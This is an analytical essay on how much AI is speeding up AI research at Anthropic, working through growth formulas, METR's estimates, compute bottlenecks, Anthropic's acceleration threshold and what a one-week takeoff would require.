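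ability = software efficiency × training computing power

Computing power and software efficiency are multiplied together, so their percentage growth rates roughly add up. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If the overall rate of progress doubles while computing power grows at the same rate as before, software has to supply 1.5 times the old total, or three times its former contribution. If software used to supply two thirds, it has to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

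Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that it matters as much as their labour:

speed of software progress = √(research labour × experiment computing power)

If computing power for experiments follows its past trend, making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the extra labour has to keep increasing to maintain the new speed. One rough estimate is that the speedup requires ten times as much labour.

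Ten times the labour here means that researchers work as if they had ten working days for every day that passes outside, which is stronger than having ten times as many researchers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this "serial labor acceleration". Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post in April 2026, thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even a factor of four by then.

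Another estimate starts from the eightfold increase in code. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, under standard economic assumptions, it implies that coding agents alone more than double what an Anthropic researcher achieves, as METR's *Notes* summarise it. A simple example shows why the two numbers can differ so much. If code counts for a third of a researcher's output, in the sense that output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code gives

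8^(1/3) = 2

times as much output.

Cotra finds it striking that her figure of ten is so close to the employees' figure of 12. The agreement is encouraging but may be a coincidence, because the polls are loose and her result depends heavily on the assumptions. For example, if the computing power for experiments had tripled relative to its old trend, three times the labour would have been enough to triple the speed of software progress.

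### Who pays for the experiments

Karthik Tadepalli bases an objection on that possibility in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power, because an idea is of little use without free chips to test it on. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but that is separate from the computing power used for research.

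Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

speed of software progress = labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

Suppose that AI makes labour *K* times as productive, and the company responds by using *K* times as much research computing power. The formula then gives

*K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*

so software progress also becomes *K* times as fast. Labour contributes 55 percent of the increase, measured by the exponents, and computing power contributes 45 percent. Applied to METR's estimate of 80 percent, this leaves 44 percent for AI's direct help and 36 percent for the additional chips.

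The calculation assumes that each extra unit of computing power costs the same as the last. This is unlikely, because a company may have to take chips from training or from paying customers. If that cost rose by a factor of about 2.5 with every doubling, the company would add much less computing power, and AI's direct share of their joint contribution would return to about 80 percent. Tadepalli's estimate therefore depends on Anthropic's costs as well as on the productivity of its researchers.

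The dispute is partly about what to count as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI caused the purchase. But it still matters which gains need new chips, because a company can give every researcher a better model overnight, whereas it has to buy, install and power new chips. If nearly half of the speed-up needs new chips, the chip supply limits how quickly the loop can accelerate.

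METR saw no evidence that algorithms, training, experiments or data would be a significant bottleneck over the following 12 months. It was not confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. One researcher it interviewed reportedly said that ideas and computing power now limited the work, and that coding no longer did. METR's finding and the researcher's statement can both be true if Anthropic expected to get enough chips to keep the work moving.

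### Whether the loop keeps speeding up

If using AI to improve AI doubles the rate of progress, progress may continue at that doubled rate for years without accelerating further. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper that Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss on METR's site, examines whether the feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself.

The answer may depend heavily on computing power. The earlier growth model, with *λ* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.4, had an exponent of 1.2 because all the feedback came through labour. Using Greenblatt's split, and holding the computing power for experiments constant, only 0.55 of that feedback remains:

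1 + (0.55 × 0.6) − 0.4 = 0.93

The exponent is now below 1. Over ten doublings of efficiency, the first version's growth rate rises fourfold, while the second version's gradually falls by almost 40 percent. The second version still improves greatly.

Better software may also let the same chips run more experiments. If the compute needed per experiment fell as fast as *A* rose, the full feedback would return, with its exponent of 1.2. So the disagreement over bottlenecks is largely about whether small experiments can replace large ones. If a method has to be tested at full size before anyone knows whether it works, reducing the compute needed for small tests will not remove the bottleneck.

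METR's measurement cannot settle this because it covers one company over a single year in which AI, staff and chips all changed. A lasting 1.9-fold speed-up could come from strong feedback that has only begun, or from a large improvement in coding tools whose benefits are mostly already in the figures. Cotra's argument about harder ideas somewhat supports the first explanation, because AI's help would have to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace.

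### Automation, thresholds and forecasts

Anthropic also publishes an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" while people supervise. The share rose from below 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so rating errors by the models could affect the result.

The index measures a share of the work, not speed. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the other 74 percent took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The last few percent could therefore matter more than the first 26, because they might be the steps that everyone else has to wait for.

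Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and research might be close to fully automated by the end of the year. But the rise from below 1 percent to 26 percent covers only six months, and the remaining tasks may be the hardest to hand over.

Anthropic's rules for managing risk include a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the company reaches this threshold when two conditions hold:

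- Overall progress is going, or Anthropic expects it to go, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The acceleration could plausibly come from AI automating research, and not from faster growth in computing power or other resources.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in a private version was just under two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

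METR said that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

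By early November, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it wrote in its filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks it already has. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the threshold. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so we can learn little about how fast AI is improving AI from a dispute over the exact crossing date.

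The results surprised some informed observers. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, according to thezvi, who himself expected something like METR's result. He now thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, sooner than most outside researchers had projected. Both call the extrapolation naive because it assumes that no new bottleneck appears. OpenAI has a later target of March 2028 for an AI researcher that can advance deep learning.

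These forecasts predict very advanced AI much sooner than most people would have a few years ago, but they mainly concern when it will arrive. A takeoff that begins in late 2027 could last three weeks or three years. Cotra's year starts from the AI of November 2026, which still works mainly as an assistant, so it includes the time AI needs to reach human level at research. On her extrapolation, the takeoff itself could be much shorter than a year, but the measurement doesn't show that it would be.

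### Two years of progress in a week

At twice the old rate, which is Anthropic's estimated rate in October 2026, two years of progress take one year. Two years is about 104 weeks, so making the same progress in one week would require about 104 times the old rate, or 52 times the October 2026 rate. Making it in three weeks would require about 35 times the old rate. Two years is only an example, and a takeoff that covered more progress in the same time would need a higher rate.

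A compounding loop could in principle get there quickly. Suppose that the rate doubles after every two years' worth of progress, starting from the present factor of two:

| Speed compared with the old rate | Time for two years' worth of progress |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year |
| 4 | 6 months |
| 8 | 3 months |
| 16 | About 6½ weeks |
| 32 | About 3 weeks |
| 64 | About 11 days |
| 128 | Less than 6 days |

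The first six stretches together take just under two years, and the seventh takes less than a week. This halving series resembles Yudkowsky's old illustration with faster computers and has the same weakness. METR's results don't show that the rate will double again, or that the steps of the loop can keep getting shorter.

At 104 times the old speed, all the slow steps would have to change. A set of experiments that used to take a month would have to finish in about seven hours, and a two-week evaluation in a little over three. The company could gain almost nothing from new chips within the week, so if growth in computing power supplied half of the old progress, software would have to improve at about 208 times its old rate to make up for it. By Cotra's formula, with no extra computing power for experiments, that would take 208², or about 43,000, times as much research labour. Nobody has tested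 the formula anywhere near that range.

Training is the hardest step to fit into a one-week takeoff. A 60-day run could not finish in time, and at 104 times the old rate, about 17 years' worth of progress would have to happen before it ended. The takeoff would therefore need training runs of a day or less, large enough gains from fine-tuning and scaffolds alone, or a single run, started weeks earlier, that produces most of the improvement.
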